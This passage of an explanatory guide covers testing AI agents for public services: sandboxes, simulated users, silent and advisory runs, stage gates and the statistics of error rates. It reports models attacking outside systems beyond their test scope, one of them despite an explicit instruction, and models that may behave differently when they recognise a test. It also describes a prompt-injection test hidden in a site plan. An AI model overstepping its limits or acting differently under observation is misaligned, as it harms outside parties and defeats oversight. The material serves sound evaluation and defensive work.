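The model did not break out of its test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had isolated the test machines from its other systems, which no agent attacked, but had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools. The institute had considered this acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A sandbox that met Krishnamurthy's requirement of isolation from production could have the same weakness, because the requirement as worded covers only the agency's own live systems.

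Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Anthropic might not have found any of these cases without stored transcripts. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed.

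Telling the agent where the boundary lies isn't enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident in a simulation. In one version, they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and put an explicit instruction not to attack in the model's summary of its earlier work. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An instruction in the main prompt might have worked better, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a boundary that protects the public.

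AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it changed before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests. Monitoring had been weak, because staff noticed the incident through general security alerts, not through any system watching the test.

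These were hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so a permit agent is much less likely to attack anyone. A more realistic accident is that the agent emails real applicants, because old applications contain their addresses. If the dummy mail server is connected to the real one, the agent could ask someone for a survey for a garage they finished two years ago. Before the agent starts, a member of staff should try to send an email and open a website from inside the sandbox, and confirm that both attempts fail.

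### How far do sandbox results carry over?

Even a fully isolated sandbox needs stand-ins for the applicants, and testers often use another language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave one agent 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. In one version 451 people played the customers, and in the other 31 language models did. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose models it completed more, up to 77.8%.

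Simulated customers were easier to serve because they volunteered all the details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

The automatic scoring was also unreliable. It checked whether the database ended up in the expected state, but the people who had played the customers considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful. They also judged a third of those it marked as successful to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can't see the database, so they may be wrong too, but this much disagreement is a good reason to have experts read every output.

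Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the result also depends on which model simulates the customer. The same agent completed 67.0% of 115 retail tasks with one simulator and 75.9% with another. If the city set its pass mark at 70%, its agent could pass or fail depending on the simulator.

They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, although one of those groups had just 22 people. Tests with simulated users had not shown this difference. Simulated users were sometimes harder for the agent than real ones, since it succeeded 30.8% of the time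 with Americans on the tasks where it never succeeded with simulated users. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the gap suggests that testing a public service on one kind of user is risky.

Real applicants can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user in tests of this kind cannot decline the goal, because the tester has fixed it. The same is true of paid participants with an assigned task, including those in both studies above. A simulated applicant will supply a third document if the permit agent asks for one, but a real applicant may abandon the loft conversion instead. Neither study involved permits, so the size of this difference among permit applicants is unknown.

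Simulated tools cause similar problems. A dummy calendar responds immediately and never double-books, so a good result is weak evidence that the agent will cope with the city's real one. The city can make the test more realistic by making the dummy calendar fail on purpose. The Australian Government's standard requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs.

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never did. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing whether it would respect limits in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. The researchers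 therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behaved better or were just better at spotting tests. In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated.

It is unclear how much this matters for routine office work, since all the scenarios were hacking challenges. However, a model could easily recognise a permit sandbox as a test if the calendar is empty and 200 applications arrive in the same minute. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion is weaker evidence, so the city should give more weight to a forbidden action in the sandbox than to a clean record there.

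A good result still supports some conclusions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes success in a test as a lower bound on what the system can do. Testers can also make statistical predictions, but only about tasks of the same kind as those tested. Suppose the permit agent makes four mistakes in 200 applications (an illustrative figure). The true error rate for applications of that kind is then probably between about 0.5% and 5%, which would mean 5 to 50 mistakes a month in production.

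| Possible conclusion | Does a good sandbox result support it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can do the task on applications like those in the test | Yes |
| The log, access limits and shutdown work | Yes, for the faults that testers tried |
| One version of the agent is better than another | Usually, if the ranking holds with several simulators and some real people |
| The agent will respect its limits in live use | Only weakly, because it may have recognised the test |
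| Applicants will understand the agent's emails and reply | No, if a model played the applicants |
| Officers will notice the agent's mistakes in daily work | No, because reviewers in a trial expect mistakes and have time to look for them |

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators, which are fast and repeatable, to compare agents broadly, and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The city could run the tests with people inside the sandbox by asking 20 residents and builders, including some who write little English or rarely use a computer, to submit invented applications. They would receive the agent's emails, so the city could find confusing wording before anyone's building work depended on it. Since none of them would be waiting for a real permit, the city still wouldn't learn how many applicants would lose patience and give up.

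## How is an agent tested alongside the existing process?

A sandbox cannot show how an agent handles current applications, so in the next stage the agent works on real cases while people still make the decisions. Letting them see the agent's output before they decide greatly changes what the test can measure.

### Three designs

In a silent run, also known as a silent trial or shadow mode, the agent works on real cases as they arrive, but only the evaluators see its output. In an advisory run, the official sees the agent's recommendation before deciding. Both are forms of parallel operation. A limited live pilot goes further, because some of the agent's output or actions reach the public. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software that controls computer networks. Shadow mode only records what the software would have done, whereas a live test sends a fraction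 of users through the new system.

| Design | Who acts on the output | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nobody | Accuracy on real cases, likely workload, faults in live data | How officials and applicants react |
| Advisory run | The official | How fast and how well officials work with the agent | What the same officials would have decided alone |
| Limited live pilot | The agent, or an official who relies on it, in a restricted set of cases | Replies, complaints, abandoned applications | Rare errors, and effects on people outside the pilot |

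Digital NSW advises agencies to compare human-only, AI-only and combined workflows. The invented city needs two runs to do that. A silent run gives it the officers' decisions and the agent's decisions on the same applications, and an advisory run shows how officers and the agent perform together. Digital NSW also suggests recording processing times, error rate and customer satisfaction before a pilot starts.

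Krishnamurthy's permit example is an advisory run, because the reviewer considers the agents' recommendations from the start. It is better to start with a silent run, because a city that started with an advisory one would never find out what its officers would have decided without the agent.

A silent run still carries some risk. The agent reads real applicants' files, so the privacy controls have to be in place. The city also has to decide what to do if the agent flags that a planned balcony may collapse and the officer has missed it. It could ask an engineer who doesn't decide any cases to read the agent's most serious warnings every day and step in if one is right. This would be worth doing even though it makes the run slightly less silent.

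### What silent runs have found

Most of the published evidence comes from medicine. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which will need surgery. On old images, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery higher than one that doesn't, so 0.50 is no better than chance. In late 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians the results. It classified every kidney as needing surgery, and its AUROC was 0.50.

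The new patients were somewhat younger, but the main cause was the file format. The researchers had developed the model on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and after retraining it was about 0.91 on a second set of new patients. The permit agent could fail in the same way if the city's old applications are clean scans and the new ones include photographs taken on a phone.

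*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial of a system of six specialised AI agents that read clinical notes and identify side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The trial used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses side effects or reports ones that aren't there. On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In a three-month silent run on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 on its yes-or-no labels for current events and 0.79 for past ones. These labels cover the cause and certainty of a side effect as well as its presence, but all of them had scored above 0.9 on the old notes. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in how clinicians write notes and in the mix of patients.

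A silent run can also help an organisation choose an agent's settings. In summer 2024, seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran software on 13,802 chest X-rays without showing staff the results. The software detects 124 kinds of finding, and the trusts had to decide which ones should move a patient up the queue. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, estimate that the widest selection of findings would have prioritised 38% of X-rays and caught 97% of visible lung cancers. The selection clinicians chose would have prioritised 22% and caught 96%. The permit city could also learn that its agent would send 300 applications a month to an environmental specialist who has time for 80 (illustrative figures).

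The Manchester run was too short to show which patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of them did and took the detection rates from a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer. Predictions of how long a patient will stay in hospital are easier to check. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored a model's unseen predictions for 1,052 admissions and compared them with the children's actual stays. Permit decisions, like the X-rays, are harder to check. If an officer wrongly waives a survey, the extension will probably stand up anyway and nobody will learn of the mistake, so the city has to pay experts to look for errors.

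*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true in that setting, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the systems. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is developing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

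### What changes when officials see the output

An advisory run can show whether people make better decisions with the agent's help, but only if some of them work without it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult this way in early 2025. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to see the alerts and ran the tool in shadow mode for the others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits.

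At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts often did not act on them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts. The results call for some caution because OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the random assignment and blind rating make them more credible.

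A silent run alone would have missed much of this, because it could have shown that the alerts were mostly good but not that clinicians would ignore them. Testing before launch had also missed the tool's slowness, which appeared only when many clinicians were using the system at once.

The clinicians who saw alerts also began to make fewer of the mistakes that triggered them. The share of visits in which the tool's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in that group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who did not see alerts. This is good for patients, but it makes evaluation harder, because the work of people who have used an agent for a month no longer shows how the office performed without it. The city should therefore finish its silent run before officers see any recommendations, or keep a separate group of officers who never see them.

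Seeing an agent's output can also make people agree more with each other without making them much more accurate. Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent run with an experiment in which 17 research staff labelled clinical notes, some with the agents' help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. Agreement between staff on the severity of side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of their severity grades did not clearly change. The odds of a completely correct answer rose by an estimated 45%, but the true rise could be as small as 1%.

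British government departments have published two evaluations of tools that assign themes to the public's written answers in consultations. These tools only label text, so they are not agents, but officials used them on real cases alongside or in place of manual analysis. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 when people and the tool labelled about 9,100 responses independently. The score was 0.93 when researchers saw the tool's labels on 720 responses and changed those they disagreed with.

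The Department for Transport acknowledges that the second result may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring may not account for the whole difference, because the two tests used different consultations and the department also improved its models. But the one question from the first live pilot also scored 0.94, which suggests that later improvements don't account for it either. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the tool and a person would independently reach the same answer.

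Agreement is not always so high when reviewers see the output. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested another tool, Consult, on a live Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers saw its labels and left them unchanged for 60% of responses, which gave an F1 score of 0.76. The median review took 23 seconds. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations in September 2026 and planned a wider rollout in 2027.

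### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the city runs its permit agent silently on 1,000 applications, and the agent and an officer each mark every application as complete or incomplete. They agree on 940 and differ on 60. The agent's rate of agreement with the officers is therefore 94%, but treating that as its accuracy would assume that the officers are always right.

To find out who is right, the city gives the 60 disputed applications to experts, who don't know which answer came from the agent. The agent is right in 33 and the officer in 27. The experts also check a random 100 of the 940 cases where the agent and the officer agreed, and find that both were wrong in 2. If that rate holds for all 940, there are about 19 shared errors.

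| | Agent | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 60 disputed cases | 27 | 33 |
| Estimated errors in the 940 agreed cases | 19 | 19 |
| Total errors in 1,000 cases | 46 (4.6%) | 52 (5.2%) |

The estimate of 19 shared errors is very uncertain because it comes from a check of only 100 agreed cases. Finding 2 errors in that check is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or roughly 2 to 66 shared errors. The agent's total error rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.9% to 9.3%. How many agreed cases the city should check depends on the decision it faces at the next stage gate.

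The shared errors count equally against the agent and the officers, so they don't affect the gap between them. But that gap is only six cases. If you tossed a fair coin 60 times, you would get a split at least as uneven as 33 to 27 about half the time. The city therefore can't conclude that its agent is better than its officers.

Errors that the agent and the officers share deserve attention even if they are rare. For example, both may follow a checklist that the council replaced last year, and a city that reviews only the cases where they disagree would miss the mistake.

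A high rate of agreement can also be mostly due to chance. If the agent and the officers each mark 90% of applications as complete, they would agree on 82% even if they picked the applications at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With 94% observed agreement, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The Department for Transport's independent test had 93% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.71, because most themes are absent from most responses and it is easy to agree that a theme is absent.

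Now suppose the city repeats the exercise as an advisory run, and officers adopt the agent's answer in 40 of the 60 disputed cases without checking which answer is right. Agreement rises from 94% to 98%, but the officers' errors fall only from 52 to 48, because they correct about 22 of their own and pick up about 18 of the agent's. The agent still makes 46 errors.

Experts do not always know the right answer either. In the Nairobi study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement (kappa) on whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error. Makinson and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. The city should have two experts review each disputed application separately and let them record that both answers were acceptable, because an agent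 that disagrees with an officer on a judgement call hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Logging disagreements and their causes

All of this depends on comparative logging, Krishnamurthy's term for recording each agent recommendation beside the human decision. Digital NSW wants agencies to be able to export the inputs, actions, outputs and times behind a decision in case somebody challenges it. The times also help the evaluation by showing whether the officer decided before or after seeing the recommendation. Krishnamurthy also recommends a dashboard that compares the agent with people in real time, which the city would have to hide from the officers during a silent run.

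Reviewers must also explain in writing why they found a suggestion unexpected. These explanations are often more useful than the agreement rate. An officer might write that the applicant had phoned to say the drainage plan was on its way, which the agent could not have known. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for smaller companies, says that shadow mode reveals hidden correction work by employees. For example, if officers routinely correct misspelt street names before anyone looks up the zoning, the agent will fail on applications that the office handles easily.

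In a silent run, officers don't see the agent's recommendations, so they can't explain why their own decisions differ. The city could show them the disputed cases after the run, or have other staff write the explanations. In an advisory run, accepting the agent's answer is less work than rejecting it if officers have to explain only rejections. Asking them to explain a random sample of agreements as well would reduce that difference.

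When several agents work on a case, evaluators also need to know where an error began. In the permit example, Krishnamurthy wants a log of every handoff between the classifying agent and the zoning agent. Suppose the classifying agent labels a restaurant as a house, so the zoning agent applies the rules for houses and approves a kitchen vent too close to a neighbour's window. Someone who saw only the final result would probably try to fix the zoning agent. To check, evaluators can correct the label and rerun the zoning agent. If it gives the right answer, the error began with the classification.

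Digital NSW warns that agents may accept each other's mistakes without question, which it calls "conformity bias". The Australian Government's standard requires agencies to measure each agent's success rate separately. If two agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and neither catches the other's errors, the final result is right only about 90% of the time.

### Checking outcomes by group

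For systems that affect the public directly, Krishnamurthy adds a weekly automated analysis of outcomes by demographic group and neighbourhood. The silent run is the best time to start, because a biased recommendation can't yet harm anyone. But weekly figures will be very noisy. A neighbourhood with 5% of the city's 1,000 monthly applications submits about 12 a week, and at an error rate of 4.6% the agent would make roughly one mistake there every two weeks. A weekly check might catch a sudden breakdown, but the city needs to combine several months of results to detect a moderate difference.

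The city should compare error rates as well as outcomes. The agent might mark more applications as incomplete in one neighbourhood because old houses there need more documents, or because it misreads handwritten forms. Only the misreading is a fault, and the experts can distinguish the two causes through their blind reviews. Comparing the agent's decisions with the officers' isn't enough, because an agent that reproduces an officer's prejudice will agree with that officer.

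The Department for Transport compared its tool's accuracy across age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language in 3,612 responses, and found no evidence of systematic bias. But it collected the responses through an online research platform, whose users probably write better English than the public as a whole. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and eleven were aged 70 or over, so the department could not analyse those groups. An agency that finds no difference between groups should report which groups were too small to check.

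Small groups can also produce misleadingly good results. Kwong and colleagues report that their final model identified 100% of the girls' kidneys that needed surgery, with an uncertainty range of 100% to 100%. But there were only six such kidneys, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 54%.

### Attacking the agent before somebody else does

Ordinary cases rarely test an agent's limits, so evaluators also have to create difficult conditions deliberately. Krishnamurthy recommends adversarial testing for due process violations, along with simulated data failures and conflicts between goals. The city's testers could hide an instruction in a site plan telling the agent to mark the application complete. They could disconnect the zoning database to see whether the agent stops or guesses. They could also tell the agent to clear the backlog by Friday and check whether it still gives applicants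 the full reply period they are entitled to.

Sources differ on when to do adversarial testing. Krishnamurthy lists it among the controls for parallel operation, whereas *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) puts it in a separate stage before shadow mode. Testing earlier is safer because an agent in shadow mode already reads real applications, and one of these could contain a malicious instruction to reveal somebody else's file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also recommends turning records from shadow mode into tests for later versions of the agent. The city can therefore attack the agent in the sandbox first, then repeat those attacks along with unusual cases from real applications.

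### Why actions are harder to test than recommendations

Evaluators can store an agent's recommendation and compare it with the officer's decision. An action is harder to evaluate because its value depends on what happens next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* defines shadow mode as running the agent on real inputs while blocking changes to outside systems and anything irreversible. The permit agent can draft an email asking for a drainage plan, but the system doesn't send it, so there is no reply. Evaluators can judge whether the request was correct and clearly worded, but not what the agent would have done with the answer.

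The problem grows with every step. Suppose the agent chooses the same action as the officer 90% of the time. After five steps, the two will have followed the same path in only about 59% of cases (0.9 to the power of 5). In the others, the file shows what happened after the officer's choice, not the agent's. For example, if the officer never asked for a drainage plan, the file won't contain one for the agent to read.

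Cases also affect each other. The silent agent may choose Tuesday at ten for an inspection, and an officer may then give that slot to somebody else. If the agent works from the real calendar, it loses its booking, and if it works from its own copy, the copy becomes less realistic every day.

Evaluators can give the agent the real, up-to-date file before each step and ask only what it would do next. This compares single decisions fairly, but doesn't show whether the agent can complete a whole case or recover from its own mistakes. To test whole cases, evaluators could have another model play the applicant, but simulated applicants tend to be more cooperative than real ones. Even an agent that only reads can affect the existing process. If it opens a shared inbox, it may mark messages as read, and an officer may then overlook them. A read-only copy is safer.

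A limited live pilot, in which the agent emails 50 real applicants, would show more with a comparison group. The city could take 100 simple applications that need another document and randomly choose 50 for the agent to email. An officer would read the agent's emails before they go out, and officers would write the other 50 themselves. The city could then compare how many applicants send the right document, how many phone to ask what the email means and how many give up. With groups this small, only large differences would be convincing. Because an officer checks the agent's emails, the pilot also can't show what would happen if the agent wrote to people on its own.

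*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends full deployment only after an organisation has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the old system. The city can't recall an email, so before the pilot begins it should also have a correction letter ready and someone available to answer the phone.

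## What evidence should move an agent to the next stage?

A stage gate needs a named decision-maker as well as criteria set beforehand, because someone has to decide whether the test results are good enough. The decision-maker can advance the agent, hold it, return it to an earlier stage or stop the project.

Suppose the invented city has run its permit agent silently and must now decide whether to let it email 50 real applicants. The gate could look like this (all figures are illustrative).

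| Outcome | What the city has found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | No serious error in 3,000 checked applications; the log and shutdown work | The limited live pilot begins |
| Hold | No serious error, but experts have checked only 1,800 applications | The silent run continues until a set date |
| Return | The supplier has replaced the model inside the agent | The new version goes back to the sandbox |
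| Stop | The agent tried to open records unrelated to an application | The city withdraws its access and ends the project |

A hold needs an end date, or staff may come to depend on an agent that never passed the gate. The decision-maker also needs the power to cancel the supplier's contract, or they will be unable to stop the project in practice.

### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

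The World Economic Forum's playbook of May 2026 includes a template for these decisions, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). This single document records what an agent may do in one workflow and is updated throughout the agent's life. A city that used the same agent for permits and parking fines would need two profiles. The template has seven sections, shown here with invented entries for the permit agent.

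| Section | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and named owner | Checks whether applications are complete; never refuses one |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Permit database, zoning map, inspection calendar |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints | May draft emails; an officer approves each one |
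| D. Controls and enforcement | How the software enforces those limits | The agent has no password for the mail server |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests and thresholds for release and for more authority | 3,000 checked applications without a serious error |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Logs, incidents and every material change | Supplier updated the model on 3 June |
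| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation cadence | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a fresh approval | Head of permits and risk officer; review in six months |

Organisations fill in the profile over three phases: design and assessment, preparation and deployment, then monitoring and improvement. Each phase ends in a phase gate, and a team that doesn't meet the criteria goes back to earlier steps. To go live, for instance, the team must show that the controls work in production, test results meet the thresholds and monitoring is running.

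Promotion gates are conditions an agent must meet before it gets more autonomy or authority, and they can apply long after it has gone live. The permit agent might enter production with authority only to draft emails, then pass a promotion gate six months later that lets it send them. An agency that equates going live with full authority has to prove before launch that the agent is ready for all of it.

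The Forum requires both the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a separate risk owner to approve the design. It also wants organisations to settle in advance who decides when the people responsible for operations and for risk disagree. The evidence must cover usefulness as well as safety, for example by comparing the agent's accuracy, speed and cost with those of staff.

Test results must also come from the exact version of the agent that the organisation plans to release. If the supplier updates the model after 2,900 clean applications, the city can't check another 100 and declare the test complete.

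The template contains no numerical thresholds. The organisation sets them according to the agent's risk tier, which it also assigns. A city could therefore complete all seven sections carefully and pass by setting a lax threshold in section E. The Forum developed the profile through workshops and interviews, and its playbook reports no results from organisations that have used it.

### What Australian agencies must show

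The Australian Government's standard for agents has a stricter rule about data: agencies must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data and assessed the data as fit for the agent's level of autonomy. The last condition matters most, because a zoning map with a few outdated plots may be adequate while an officer checks every result, but not once the agent writes to applicants on its own. The rule sets no numerical threshold, so each agency decides how many outdated plots are acceptable.

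Digital NSW has a 13-item checklist for agencies about to put an agent into production. Before launch, they should:

- obtain senior approval, update the risk assessment and apply the lessons of the pilot
- activate guardrails and monitoring, audit the agent's access to tools, and set limits on its connections to other systems
- check the data and models, and test communication between agents
- train the team and rehearse a manual takeover
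- enter the agent in the asset register, schedule reviews and check how many agents its owner already has

The checklist is optional, and its only number is the last item's default limit of three to five agents per owner. That limits each owner's workload, but the checklist sets no maximum error rate for an agent. Most of the other items are tasks for the agency rather than results the agent must achieve, so an agency could complete nearly all of them with an agent that gets a tenth of its cases wrong. The item closest to a performance test is confirming that the pilot improved the agency's chosen measures.

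National or state guidance can reasonably leave out numerical thresholds, since any single error rate would be too strict for an agent that tidies an archive or too lax for one that refuses permits. Each agency therefore needs a way to choose its own threshold and to work out how much testing would show that an agent meets it.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the city defines a serious error as a letter that wrongly tells someone to demolish part of their home, and accepts at most one per 1,000 applications. The silent run has produced no such letter so far. How long must the run continue before the city can be reasonably confident that the agent meets this limit?

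If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The city takes the rate at which this chance falls to 5% as the 95% upper bound, because a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

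After 300 clean cases, the city can rule out error rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean cases, or three months of applications. But an agent can be safe on average and still fail a small group, such as applicants who write in another language. If that group submits 5% of applications, the city will need five years to collect 3,000 cases from it, out of 60,000 applications in total.

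| Highest acceptable rate | Clean cases needed | Time for all applicants | Time for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 days | 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months | 5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 years | 50 years |

These figures assume that no serious error occurs. With one error, the city needs about 4,750 cases to reach the same bound of 1 in 1,000, and with two it needs about 6,300. A zero-error test can also fail a good agent. An agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than the city requires, has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 3,000. The city might prefer to allow one error in 4,750 cases, but it has to choose that plan beforehand, because a team that can extend the run after every error gets extra chances to pass.

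The cases also have to be independent. If a developer applies to build 40 identical houses, the agent will probably treat them all alike, so they count as little more than one case. "No serious error" also means only that reviewers found none. If they notice only half of the serious errors, the city needs twice as many cases, about 6,000.

Checking also takes a lot of expert time. At the illustrative 15 minutes per application used earlier, experts need 750 hours to check 3,000 applications, and they have to repeat most of that work when the supplier releases a new version.

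### When the numbers are out of reach

Few agents will stay unchanged for five years, so the city needs another basis for its decision when a group is small or an error is very rare.

The city can look for errors where they are most likely. Suppose a wrongful demolition letter is possible only for buildings with an incomplete permit history, which make up a tenth of applications (again, illustrative). An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 then corresponds to 1 in 100 among those buildings, and 300 clean cases are enough. These cases still take three months to arrive, but checking them takes 75 hours instead of 750. The city can avoid the wait by taking the 300 cases from its archive. For the group that submits 5% of applications, five years of archives would contain the 3,000 cases the city needs.

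Targeted sampling depends on the city being right about where the danger is, so the city should also check a random sample of the other applications. Archived cases may differ from new ones, as they did for the kidney model that failed when its images arrived in a different file format. Archived cases are also poor evidence if the supplier used them to improve the agent.

Simulations are more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Simulated cases are plentiful, but 3,000 variations on 30 invented applications provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent cases. The rule of three would at best bound the agent's error rate on simulated applications, and its error rate on real ones could be much higher.

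It is often best to limit the agent's authority so that the city doesn't have to prove that serious errors are rare. The city could set up the agent so that it can send only fixed letter templates, none of which mentions demolition. The worst remaining mistake might be an unnecessary request for a document. The city can withdraw such a request and refund the applicant's costs, so it can tolerate a higher error rate, and a few hundred cases would be enough to estimate that rate.

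This limit makes the agent less useful, because an officer has to write the letters that no template covers. It also works only if the software enforces it. But it protects the small group from the first day, whereas statistical proof would take five years. The city can then add permissions one at a time as evidence accumulates, which is how the Forum's promotion gates are supposed to work.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

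Utah has tried a staged release in which human review decreases as the agent handles more cases. A private company, Doctronic, owns the agent, but the state government set the terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has signatures from October 2025, and the service was live by January 2026.

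A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The agent checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 common drugs but cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

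Utah has a similar agreement with Legion, whose agent renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach set rates of agreement with physicians. Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Doctronic's pass mark | Legion's pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | None stated | Over 98% agreement |
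| 2 | Next 1,000 | All, afterwards | None stated | Over 99% agreement |
| 3 | All later cases | A monthly sample (5–10% for Doctronic) | None stated | None stated |

Doctronic's agreement specifies when review may decrease but not how good the results must be. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before phase 2 begins, but it doesn't define consistent safety. Some of the agreement's other benchmarks are poor measures of safety. For example, a high approval rate could mean that the agent is accurate or too lenient.

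TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months of the pilot. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Physicians agreed with the agent in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

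Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. Both the 91% and the 97% would fall short of Legion's threshold for phase 1, although the two companies may not count agreement in the same way.

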